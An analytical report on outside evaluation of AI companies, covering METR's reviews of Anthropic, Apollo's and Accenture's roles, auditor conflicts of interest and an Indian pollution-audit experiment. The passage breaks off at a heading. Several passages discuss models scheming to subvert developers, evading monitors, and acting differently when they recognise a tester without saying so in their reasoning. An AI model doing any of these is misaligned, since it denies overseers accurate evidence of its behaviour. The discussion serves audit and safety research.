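Outside evaluators at Anthropic now have a firmer right to publish. As late as April 2026, Anthropic could have vetoed a review by METR, though it didn't. It is less clear whether Anthropic's right to redact has narrowed. Its October terms limit redactions to narrow categories, but three weeks later METR published its research assessment under terms that let Anthropic remove anything that wasn't already public. This may be because the assessment began a month before Amodei's pledge. METR's next report should show which terms now apply.

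OpenAI gives its assessors "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the agreements and considers all four organisations good choices. But he objects that partial access falls short of what Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz reads this as a retreat but hopes the pilot leads to something stronger.

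METR's first assessment at OpenAI is limited to misaligned behaviour in one training run, the company's largest so far that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can sample saved versions of the model, records of what the model did, and alerts from OpenAI's monitors. A small team can probably finish such a study in a few months, which is a fair reason to start with one run. But readers could learn nothing about the company's other runs from a favourable report. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a separate test of the monitors.

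Goodfire's agreement is closer to consulting than to an audit. Its researchers will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire turned down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it doesn't count as an independent assessment of them.

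### How to audit a claim about subversion

Apollo's method is to turn safety into claims that evidence could contradict. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines scheming as the covert, strategic pursuit of goals that the developers didn't intend. The paper then narrows the question to subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods by which people align and control it or its successors. To continue developing frontier AI safely, Apollo argues, a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence:

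1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company used it internally.
4. Monitoring would detect reasoning that leads to subversion.

Each claim needs different evidence. For the claim about training, an evaluator could look for cases where a model was rewarded after hiding something from its overseers. Random samples are of limited use. If 1,000 randomly chosen episodes contain no such case, the true share is probably below 0.3 percent, but that could still mean 30,000 cases in a run of ten million episodes. The evaluator therefore also needs records of what the monitors flagged and how the developers responded, which can point to suspicious episodes.

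One confirmed attempt at subversion would disprove the claim about internal use. A clean record can support the claim but not prove it, and the strength of that support depends on the claim about detection. Suppose a model made three attempts. If the monitors catch 90 percent of attempts, the chance that they missed all three is 0.1³, or 0.1 percent. If they catch only 30 percent, the chance is 0.7³, or 34 percent. Both figures assume independent misses, but a model that avoided a monitor once would probably avoid it again in the same way. An evaluator should therefore measure the monitors' detection rate, for example with planted cases, before treating a clean record as evidence.

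Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) applies these claims at OpenAI. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining three claims. If all six people work full-time, the pilot will take 24 person-months, roughly four times the effort METR put into its research assessment at Anthropic.

Apollo's October paper requires that subversive reasoning "would be detected", whereas the pilot assesses whether it would be detectable. A careful reader might spot a suspicious passage that all of OpenAI's monitors miss. The pilot's conclusion on this claim will be much more informative if Apollo tests the monitors as OpenAI runs them.

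Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo would have to find a log that showed the gap or ask OpenAI to attest to it. The rule protects readers from rumours and misunderstandings, and it resembles the ordinary requirement that audit evidence be verifiable. It also gives OpenAI some control over facts that exist only in people's memories. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

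Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach but writes in a personal capacity, doubts that verification should come first. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company publishes a set of claims covering all the important questions. The field also lacks settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Cotra would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and publish much more evidence, as scientists do.

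Apollo's approach partly answers this, because Apollo wrote the claims itself instead of waiting for a developer to supply them. Some of the claims are still imprecise. Two competent teams could disagree about which tests count as "strong", and a developer that failed one team's tests could prefer the other's definition. Apollo Research also concedes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding may achieve little if evaluators get too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

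### METR's review of a 16-person survey

METR has done both kinds of work at Anthropic, starting with a check of the company's own arguments. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's case that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR saw both redacted and unredacted versions of the company's drafts.

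A later review shows more clearly what such a check can find. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it.

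METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in this evidence:

- The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. All 16 employees could have chosen it while believing that the chance was 40 percent.
- Five employees first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five for clarification, and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. One of them had never directly answered the question.
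- The survey's title and introduction told employees that it would help decide whether the company could rule out a higher risk level, which may have encouraged reassuring answers.
- METR's earlier experiments on software developers had made it sceptical that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But if a company questions only the employees who gave worrying answers, the follow-up can only make the result more reassuring.

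In its review, METR also objected to Anthropic treating the lack of full automation as enough to keep the risk low. METR argued that AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose the research direction, for example if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated research in a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. The most useful finding, which the shared conclusion doesn't show, is that Anthropic's method could have given the same reassurance about a more dangerous model.

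METR did not examine the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, or investigate in depth whether automation of AI research gives early warning of automation in other fields. It also didn't judge whether Anthropic was right to keep some evidence out of the public report. Anthropic made no redactions. METR expected Anthropic to correct the description of the survey, so it removed its objection to that description from the updated version of its review.

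Companies in METR's broader pilot, published in May, could leave quietly. The September pledges make that harder because a company that dismissed its evaluators would have to explain why.

METR's next review disagreed with Anthropic on a more important point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers learned this 16 weeks after July 15. The threshold is meant to give people time to prepare, so a delay that long matters, especially if Anthropic's models are improving faster than before.

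### The speed of Anthropic's research

METR investigated that speed in an assessment published the same day. It asked how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's own research, which was an open question rather than a claim to check.

It estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on clearly specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny, the main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, that score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

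The interval understates the uncertainty. With other reasonable choices in the analysis, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and it falls to 1.4 when the data include other developers' models. METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3.

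METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would by this estimate still be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. Other causes probably played a larger role in late 2025.

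Lorica also notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. Much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the result applies to messier work. The estimate is probably the best public one for any AI company, but "about twice" is a rough summary of a wide range.

### Conclusions without their evidence

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

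The missing evidence matters more than usual because much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to read it. Another team might have reached a different figure from the same data, and readers cannot tell how large the difference would be.

Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report, in a reply dated December 4. White says the omitted information is commercially sensitive and likely to speed up other AI developers. White accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify, calls this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess, and broadly agrees with METR's conclusions.

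The argument about other developers has some merit, since a company that believes AI is advancing too fast has a reason not to publish methods that would help its competitors advance. But the same redactions protect its commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell which motive led to any particular one. Anthropic's agreement with the findings doesn't settle the matter either, because faster research raises safety concerns but also reflects well on a product that Anthropic sells.

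Critics expected this problem. In September, Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko she predicted that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko the same month that he thought Amodei had "already lost the game" by reserving a right to redact in the first proposal. Amodei had promised that Anthropic would not redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable. The November report appears consistent with that promise, but it also shows that a company can keep such a promise by leaving in every finding and still redact the reasons for believing them.

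Cotra gives three reasons for publishing the evidence itself. Companies learn about each other's safety methods mostly from public documents, so detailed reports would help them copy what works. Scientists outside the industry, who would gain much less than company employees from faster development, could join the debate. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra accepts that companies' secrets rule out perfect transparency. METR's report on the Hugging Face breach, for example, explained its methods but did not include its prompts or code.

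When a company can't publish its evidence, a second evaluator could read the full version and say whether it would have reached the same conclusion. The UK's AI Security Institute already works with Anthropic on the security of its models, so it might be able to do this without Anthropic disclosing anything new to competitors. This would be a much weaker check than publication, but it would at least test whether METR's judgement depends on which evaluator reads the evidence.

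### When a model recognises the tester

An evaluator with full access still has to interpret the model's behavior, which may be different for evaluators. Transluce reported in August 2026 that frontier models adapt to who the user appears to be. Its researchers gave the models the same tasks and changed only the identity they presented. According to Krywko, the effects were small on average. When the user appeared to work at an AI lab, the models tended to answer more cautiously, with longer and more critical reasoning.

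A model may behave differently with apparent lab employees without being deceptive, just as a doctor speaks differently to a colleague than to a patient. But even a harmless habit can distort an audit. Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 6 percent of conversations with ordinary customers and 4 percent of those with apparent lab employees (the figures are invented). An auditor who looks like an employee would underestimate the failure rate for ordinary customers by a third.

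A small average can also hide large differences. An average of two points across 100 tasks could mean two points on every task, or 20 points on ten tasks and zero on the other 90. If those ten tasks were the dangerous ones, the average would be badly misleading.

Embedding could make this worse. An evaluator who works on a company laptop, with a company account and internal tools, may look exactly like the lab employees with whom Transluce's models behaved best. One precaution is to run each test under several identities and report the results separately. An evaluator would need almost 1,900 independent conversations under each identity to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 4 and 6 percent.

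Reading the model's reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to catch the problem. Older models sometimes wrote that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models no longer visibly do this and that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem. The finding also bears on Apollo's claim about detection. Recognising a tester isn't subversion, but if a model can act on a belief about its tester without writing it down, an evaluator can't assume that it would write down a plan to subvert its developers.

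Chiodo recommends sampling how models behave when they have no indication of being observed. Embedded evaluators are well placed to do this because they can read records of ordinary internal use from before the audit began. Steinhardt objects that random samples don't help people anticipate new problems. Both are right, because records of real use can show whether test results are typical, while tests can cover dangerous situations that haven't yet occurred.

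### Friends as auditors

Chiodo's advice on access gives reasons both for and against embedding evaluators. Chiodo argues that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none, because auditors primarily need access to people. Embedding provides that access. But evaluators who have a desk, a badge and an invitation to Friday drinks may come to see the staff as friends and find it hard to criticise them. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

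Before METR began working inside an AI company, some of its staff already had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it worked from a shared research centre that also hosted some AI lab staff, according to a METR disclosure that Gyges quotes. Accountants would generally have to step aside if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Gyges argues that by this standard METR would probably have to recuse itself from work on Anthropic. Anthropic's published independence requirement is mainly that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, so an evaluator could meet it while sharing a house with an engineer whose work is under review.

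METR's record is some evidence against the strongest version of this criticism. METR wrote that Anthropic's survey couldn't support the company's conclusion, and that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold. Both findings would be awkward to publish about friends. But they don't show what a more distant evaluator would have added, for example to the pilot report, from which METR left out some unflattering claims.

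Companies could reduce the problem by rotating evaluators, though they would have to train each newcomer in complicated internal systems. They could also bring in several organisations with different loyalties, as OpenAI has begun to do. Neither measure deals with the shortage of staff. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it lacks. Six people can't cover all those roles at a frontier company. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made a similar point about Anthropic's announcement, saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests are important alongside access. Brookings asked in September how anyone could ensure that the results of such access are useful.

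Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. The two are more alike in daily access than in authority. A bank can't dismiss its regulator, but, as Gyges points out, Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. METR can publish a critical report and say publicly that a redaction was unjustified, but it can't stop Anthropic from training its next model.

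## Auditors that also sell products or services

METR did not charge Anthropic for assessing the company's research. Accenture, a consulting firm that also evaluates Anthropic, earns money by helping businesses adopt Anthropic's models. This is a conflict of interest, a tie that gives an auditor a reason to reach a particular finding. Such a tie can give an auditor reason to be harsh as well as lenient, but it isn't evidence that any finding is wrong.

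### Five kinds of conflict

The refund shop could run into five kinds of conflict when it looks for an auditor. The examples are invented.

| Conflict | Example | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing one's own work | The auditor designed the screen on which employees approve refunds | Lenient, because any fault is the auditor's own mistake |
| Selling the repair | The auditor sells training for employees who miss wrong refunds | Harsh before the sale, lenient after it |
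| Selling a rival or complementary product | The auditor sells a competing refund agent, or installs this one for other shops | Harsh towards a rival, lenient towards a product it helps to sell |
| Depending on the auditee for other business | The agent's vendor pays the auditor ten times the audit fee for consulting | Lenient |
| Writing the standard | The auditor wrote the list of tests the agent must pass | Either way, through the choice of tests |

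Auditing one's own work is a problem even for honest people. A designer who forgot to show the recipient's name on an approval screen will probably forget to check for it during the audit.

An auditor that also sells fixes has a reason to look hardest for the problems it can fix. If it sells staff training, it might put little effort into testing the stop button and plant unusually subtle errors among the refunds that a shop's reviewers check, so that they seem to need a course. Once the shop has paid for the course, another bad result would reflect badly on the training, so the auditor has a reason to plant easier errors. An improvement measured by the same auditor is therefore weak evidence that the training worked.

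A company that writes an audit standard can influence the outcome of audits without distorting any findings. If it owns a large collection of adversarial prompts, for example, it could make resistance to them mandatory and leave tests of human reviewers optional. Every auditor who applied the standard would repeat the omission, so hiring a different one wouldn't fix it. The company might prefer an easy standard, which attracts more applicants, or a demanding one, which creates more paid work preparing them.

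Conflicts of interest that bias an auditor in opposite directions don't reliably cancel out. An auditor might judge an AI agent too leniently because the agent's vendor is a client, and judge a shop's staff too harshly because the auditor sells training.

### Accenture as Anthropic's partner and evaluator

Accenture and Anthropic expanded their commercial partnership in December 2025. Anthropic announced that Accenture would have a dedicated business group, about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude models, and tens of thousands of its developers would use Claude Code. Amodei called this Anthropic's "largest ever deployment". The companies also planned joint products, starting with one that helps technology chiefs adopt AI in software development and measure the gains. According to *Anthropic and Accenture sign multi-year AI strategic partnership* (Szkutak, 2025), the deal runs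 for three years on undisclosed financial terms. Accenture also advertises Cyber.AI, a cybersecurity platform it launched with Anthropic.

In September 2026, Accenture became an evaluator as well. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists Accenture's tasks as evaluating and attacking models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work. Anthropic's investment is not a fee to Accenture, but Anthropic will fund the evaluations directly, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

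Some of these ties would give an auditor a reason to be lenient. If Accenture reported serious faults in Claude, it could find Claude projects harder to sell and strain its relationship with a major partner.

Accenture also has interests that favour strictness. Its developers use Claude Code, so the firm has a reason to want the tool's faults found, although it could report them to Anthropic privately. A warning that AI models are becoming dangerously good at hacking could increase demand for Cyber.AI. Accenture also announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). It could therefore offer OpenAI's models to clients who lost faith in Claude. There is no public evidence that any of these interests has affected a finding.

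Anthropic acknowledges the weakness of the arrangement. Stanciuc reports that the company would prefer pooled or government funding, but that neither exists yet. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and says that it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

Anthropic and Accenture both plan to work with others in similar roles, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic and Accenture to partner in frontier AI models evaluation* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report. More evaluators would bring in different interests. For example, Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face, which might gain from a harsh finding about Claude because it distributes competing open models.

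Accenture has put Faculty, its specialist AI business, in charge of the evaluations. Before Accenture bought it, Faculty had worked on AI safety, including with OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, according to AI Spectrum India. It is less clear how separate Faculty is from the people who sell Claude projects. At the time of the purchase, Faculty's staff of about 400 were due to integrate with Accenture's teams. Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK's Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) reported that Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, would become Accenture's chief technology officer. These plans came eight months before the evaluator deal, so Accenture may have separated the evaluators since.

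A right to publish without a veto, which METR has at Anthropic, protects an evaluator who wants to publish a damaging finding, but it has no effect on one who would prefer not to look for problems.

### Accenture's own certificates for agents

Accenture also runs a certification scheme for agents on AI Refinery, its platform for building and coordinating them. *Certifying Agents* describes two ratings. The maturity rating runs from level 1 to 5 and uses the same user roles as Feng and colleagues' scale, from operator to observer. The readiness rating has seven tiers, from a concept to production in a heavily regulated business.

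Each readiness tier above the concept stage has gates for performance, security, and compatibility with other software. A customer-facing agent must pass tests on real data and under heavy load, and earn the top grade for both security and compatibility. Regulated uses also require a full audit trail and a sign-off on compliance with laws such as the GDPR. None of the gates tests whether employees would catch a wrong refund.

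The maturity level is based on less evidence. According to Accenture's *Agent Maturity*, a language model uses the agent's metadata to answer three yes-or-no questions for each level. The questions for level 3 ask whether several agents coordinate, pass information to each other and have distinct roles. Feng and colleagues define level 3 differently, as an agent that constantly consults its user. A refund agent that did this but worked alone would get three noes from Accenture, so a buyer who knew only Feng and colleagues' scale would misread Accenture's.

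A sample certificate, which Accenture labels as in development, places an investment-research system at level 3 because its agents have specialised roles and exchange information. The data behind the sample include a 97 percent success rate but not the number of trials.

Accenture wrote this standard, owns the platform and certifies the agents that make the platform attractive to customers. If it also built the agent, the certificate is a first-party assessment. The standard's main safeguard is a cryptographically sealed chain of evidence, made up of a fixed snapshot of the code, test plans, and test and security reports. An outside auditor could use this evidence to detect later changes, but Accenture still chooses the tests and the pass marks. The scheme may well help a company keep track of thousands of agents, but its certificates are not independent assessments.

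### Apollo Research and its monitoring tool

Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators, is also building Watcher, a monitoring tool for coding agents, which it describes in *Reducing the risk*. Part of Apollo's pilot at OpenAI concerns whether monitoring could detect a model's plans to subvert its developers. A bad result for OpenAI's monitors would be an argument for buying Watcher, so Apollo has a reason to be harsh. If OpenAI adopted Watcher, Apollo would be grading its own product and would have a reason to be lenient.

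Apollo's earlier work creates a more immediate overlap. In September 2026, Apollo attacked Codex auto-review, an automatic check on OpenAI's coding agent, to find its vulnerabilities, and it is now working with OpenAI to mitigate them. If the pilot covers the repaired version, Apollo will partly be judging its own advice. Because its knowledge of the old vulnerabilities is useful for the new assessment, the best solution may be for Apollo to suggest attacks and someone else to decide whether the repairs work.

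Apollo Research also argues that outsiders should routinely assess training runs, and says it intends to do this work. Apollo would gain work if developers or regulators accepted this argument, so they should also consult people who would not gain work from it.

Apollo Research has published some details of its conflict-of-interest policy. It generally asks for a fair market price and refuses work whose pay depends on the outcome. It also refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates, outside the contracts for that work. Anyone with a financial interest in an organisation must stay out of its evaluation. These rules deal fairly well with money from the auditee. As worded, they would let an employee who stood to gain from Watcher's sales assess a rival monitor, because that employee has no financial interest in the auditee. An unpublished rule may cover this case.

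### Whether an insurer has reason to be strict

AIUC has more roles than Accenture or Apollo, from writing the AIUC-1 standard to insuring certified agents. Zack Korman has argued that this creates conflicts of interest at every step, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit-rating agencies, which earn fees from the companies they rate and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

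AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money directly. Suppose AIUC charges $10,000 a year to insure the refund agent and would owe $500,000 after a serious fraud (the figures are invented). If the yearly chance of such a fraud is 1 percent, the expected payout is $5,000 a year, and AIUC makes money on average. A hidden fault that raises the chance to 4 percent brings the expected payout to $20,000, twice the premium. AIUC would have a strong reason to find that fault before issuing the certificate. An auditor without an insurance business would risk little more than its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit.

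The incentive depends on the terms of the policy. If AIUC's liability is capped at $200,000, the expected payout at a 4 percent risk is $8,000, and the faulty agent is profitable to insure however much damage it does to others. AIUC could also charge $25,000 for full cover instead of requiring a repair. If another insurer carries part of the risk, AIUC's share of the loss shrinks. If the vendor buys the certificate without a policy, AIUC has no insured loss.

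Even a strict insurer cares mainly about the losses it pays for. It has a reason to test for large thefts but little reason to check whether an agent wrongly refuses $20 refunds to honest customers, because they will rarely sue. It may also judge an unusual agent too harshly, because it pays when the agent fails but doesn't share the benefits when it works well. After an incident, the insurer would save money if investigators blamed something the policy excludes.

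Timing weakens the incentive further. Premiums arrive immediately, but a rare failure may take years to occur, and a young company needs customers now. A fault in one popular model could also lead to claims on many certified agents at once, and that risk is hard to price without past cases.

The founders' argument is therefore reasonable for large, insured losses and weak for everything else. AIUC could make the argument easier to judge by publishing what share of certified agents it insures, how much of each loss it bears and how many claims it has paid.

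### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

On September 18, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Accenture's new role, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and organisation leaders published an open letter on embedded evaluation. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions. The independence condition requires evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose and mitigate potential conflicts. At a minimum, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business" with them, and no payment or other reward should depend on its findings.

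The remaining conditions are several evaluators with different viewpoints, transparency about methods and terms, protection from retaliation, and access equivalent to a highly privileged employee's. Signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Miles Brundage of AVERI and AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani, all in a personal capacity. Some signatories lead evaluation organisations that could gain work if companies followed the letter.

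The next table applies the minimum requirements to four arrangements. The letter concerns evaluators inside frontier AI companies, so its requirements apply only by analogy to AIUC's certification of other companies' agents.

| Arrangement | Owned or governed by the auditee | Other significant business | Reward that depends on findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it; METR took no payment for its research assessment |
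| Apollo at OpenAI | No sign of it | Unclear; Apollo helps to repair a monitor, and there is no sign that OpenAI buys Watcher | Apollo's policy forbids it |
| Accenture at Anthropic | No sign of it | Yes | No sign of it |
| AIUC and the vendors it certifies | No sign of it | Yes, where AIUC also insures the vendor | Partly, because a pass lets AIUC sell insurance |

Based on public evidence, METR meets all three requirements. The broader duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts still covers its staff's social ties to AI companies, which METR has disclosed. Apollo probably meets the requirements as long as OpenAI doesn't become a Watcher customer.

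Accenture doesn't meet the Forum's requirement on other business. The letter leaves "significant" undefined, but a dedicated business group and Anthropic's largest deployment are hard to describe as minor. Accenture might still satisfy Anthropic's own criterion, which is narrower and rules out equity and financial or operational dependence. A large consultancy with many other clients may not depend on Anthropic financially, although tens of thousands of Accenture's developers use Claude Code, which could count as operational dependence.

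### What the remedies can fix

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and it works best when it is specific. The refund shop learns little from a statement that "the auditor has commercial ties to the vendor." It would learn more from the size of the audit fee, the auditor's other income from the vendor, and a list of products that compete with the controls under review. Because the financial terms of Accenture's commercial partnership are secret, readers can't compare the value of that business with what Anthropic pays for evaluation. Even with full disclosure, readers have to guess how far to discount a finding, and when an auditor has several conflicts, it may not be obvious which way they bias the result.

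Separate teams can reduce the pressure on individual evaluators. The separation should cover pay, promotion and the approval of reports, because a sales manager could still decide the bonus of an evaluator who has a different office or job title. Even then, the firm has an interest in the result, and senior executives oversee both teams. The Forum's letter calls for evaluators to have a direct line to the auditee's board, which would at least let them report findings that executives at either the auditor or the auditee wanted to suppress.

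Under a ban on selling both services, the shop's auditor couldn't sell training to the shop or consulting to the agent's vendor, so neither a harsh nor a lenient report could help it win that work. The auditor would still want to be hired for the next audit, which depends on who chooses and pays the auditor.

Replacing the auditor after a set time limits friendships with the audited company's staff and gives the next auditor a chance to find what the last one missed. Rotation does less about conflicts that arise because the auditor's firm sells other products or services. If Accenture sent new evaluators to Anthropic every year, all of them would still work for a firm that sells Claude projects. Rotating whole firms would help more, but in a small field the work might only move between the same few organisations.

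A cooling-off period is a required wait between two roles. For example, a firm that designed the shop's approval screen might have to wait two years before auditing it, and an auditor might have to wait a year before accepting a job or consulting contract from the vendor. AI products change so quickly that the old screen may be gone within months, so a shorter wait can keep a firm from auditing its own work. Loyalties and hopes of future business can last much longer, so the wait after an audit probably matters more.

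A second auditor can check the work of a conflicted one at modest cost. Suppose the first auditor reports 200 successful trials of the refund agent, but ten of them were actually failures. A second auditor who checks the evidence from 30 randomly chosen trials has about an 81 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten. Sampling can catch misreported results if the original evidence survives, but it wouldn't reveal tests that the first auditor chose not to run, so the second auditor also needs to choose some new ones. The Forum's signatories want companies to let evaluators publish how their conclusions differ from those of other evaluators and the company's staff, which would make such a check more useful to outsiders.

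If AIUC-1 is biased, a second auditor who follows it will miss the same problems as the first. To prevent this, someone with no stake in AIUC's tests or insurance would have to decide what the standard covers and when a control may be optional. Outside contributors already help write the standard, but their advice is a weaker safeguard than the power to overrule AIUC would be.

### When expertise is scarce

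Strict bans could leave too few competent auditors. Few people specialise in this work, and some of them learned it by helping AI companies. Apollo has tested monitors for both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Faculty has worked with both companies. Excluding everyone with a past commercial tie would remove much of this experience. A rule that also covered friendships could exclude METR from work on Anthropic, as Gyges points out.

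Building products can also make people better auditors. Apollo's researchers have presumably learned from Watcher how a monitor fails, and Accenture sees how large companies use Claude. An auditor with no commercial experience might be impartial and still overlook the same faults as the vendor.

The shortage of auditors is a better argument for a narrow or gradual ban than for no ban. Accenture and Anthropic together expect to invest at least $2 billion in evaluation capacity, so the shortage may ease, and a temporary exception could then be phased out. In the meantime, a ban could cover only the part of an audit where the conflict arises. Apollo could assess whether OpenAI's training rewards subversion, since Watcher gives it little reason to favour either answer, and leave the verdict on the monitors to an organisation that isn't building one. METR's provisionally agreed test of those monitors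 could provide that verdict.

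## What changed when auditors were paid differently

An auditor that sells nothing else to the company it audits still has a reason to please it, because under the auditee-pays model the company decides whether to hire the auditor again. A field experiment with factories in India provides the most direct evidence of what happens when someone else makes that decision.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

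In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly pollution audits for highly polluting plants, which chose and paid their own auditors. The rules already contained common safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. Even so, auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), less than the cost of taking the measurements.

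Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. They randomly placed 233 of 473 plants in a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system ran for two years and had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
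2. A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) in the first year. That covered the measurements and a small profit. Plants in the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

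To score accuracy, the team subtracted the college's reading from the auditor's for each pollutant, put the differences on a common scale and averaged them. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average, so consistent under-reporting affected the score more than ordinary measurement noise did.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of plants in the old system. The next table compares the two groups. The figures for the new system follow from the paper's regression estimates.

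| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| According to the repeat measurement | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. The old system's readings for suspended particles suggest that auditors had been inventing numbers. Auditors reported 73 percent of plants just below the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, but only 19 percent were in that range when the measurements were repeated. The new system reduced this bunching, but auditors still reported 39 percent of plants in that range, compared with 14 percent in the repeat measurements.

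In the second year, 15 audit firms worked in both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports across the two systems and found that auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant in the new one. The arrival of more honest firms therefore can't fully explain the change.

Plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the four economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28 percent. It came mainly from water pollution and the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The 0.21 estimate is sensitive to a few extreme readings and falls to 0.11 if the top 1 percent are capped.

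The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases just above the limit. The worst polluters therefore had the most to lose from an honest report.

### Which change made the difference

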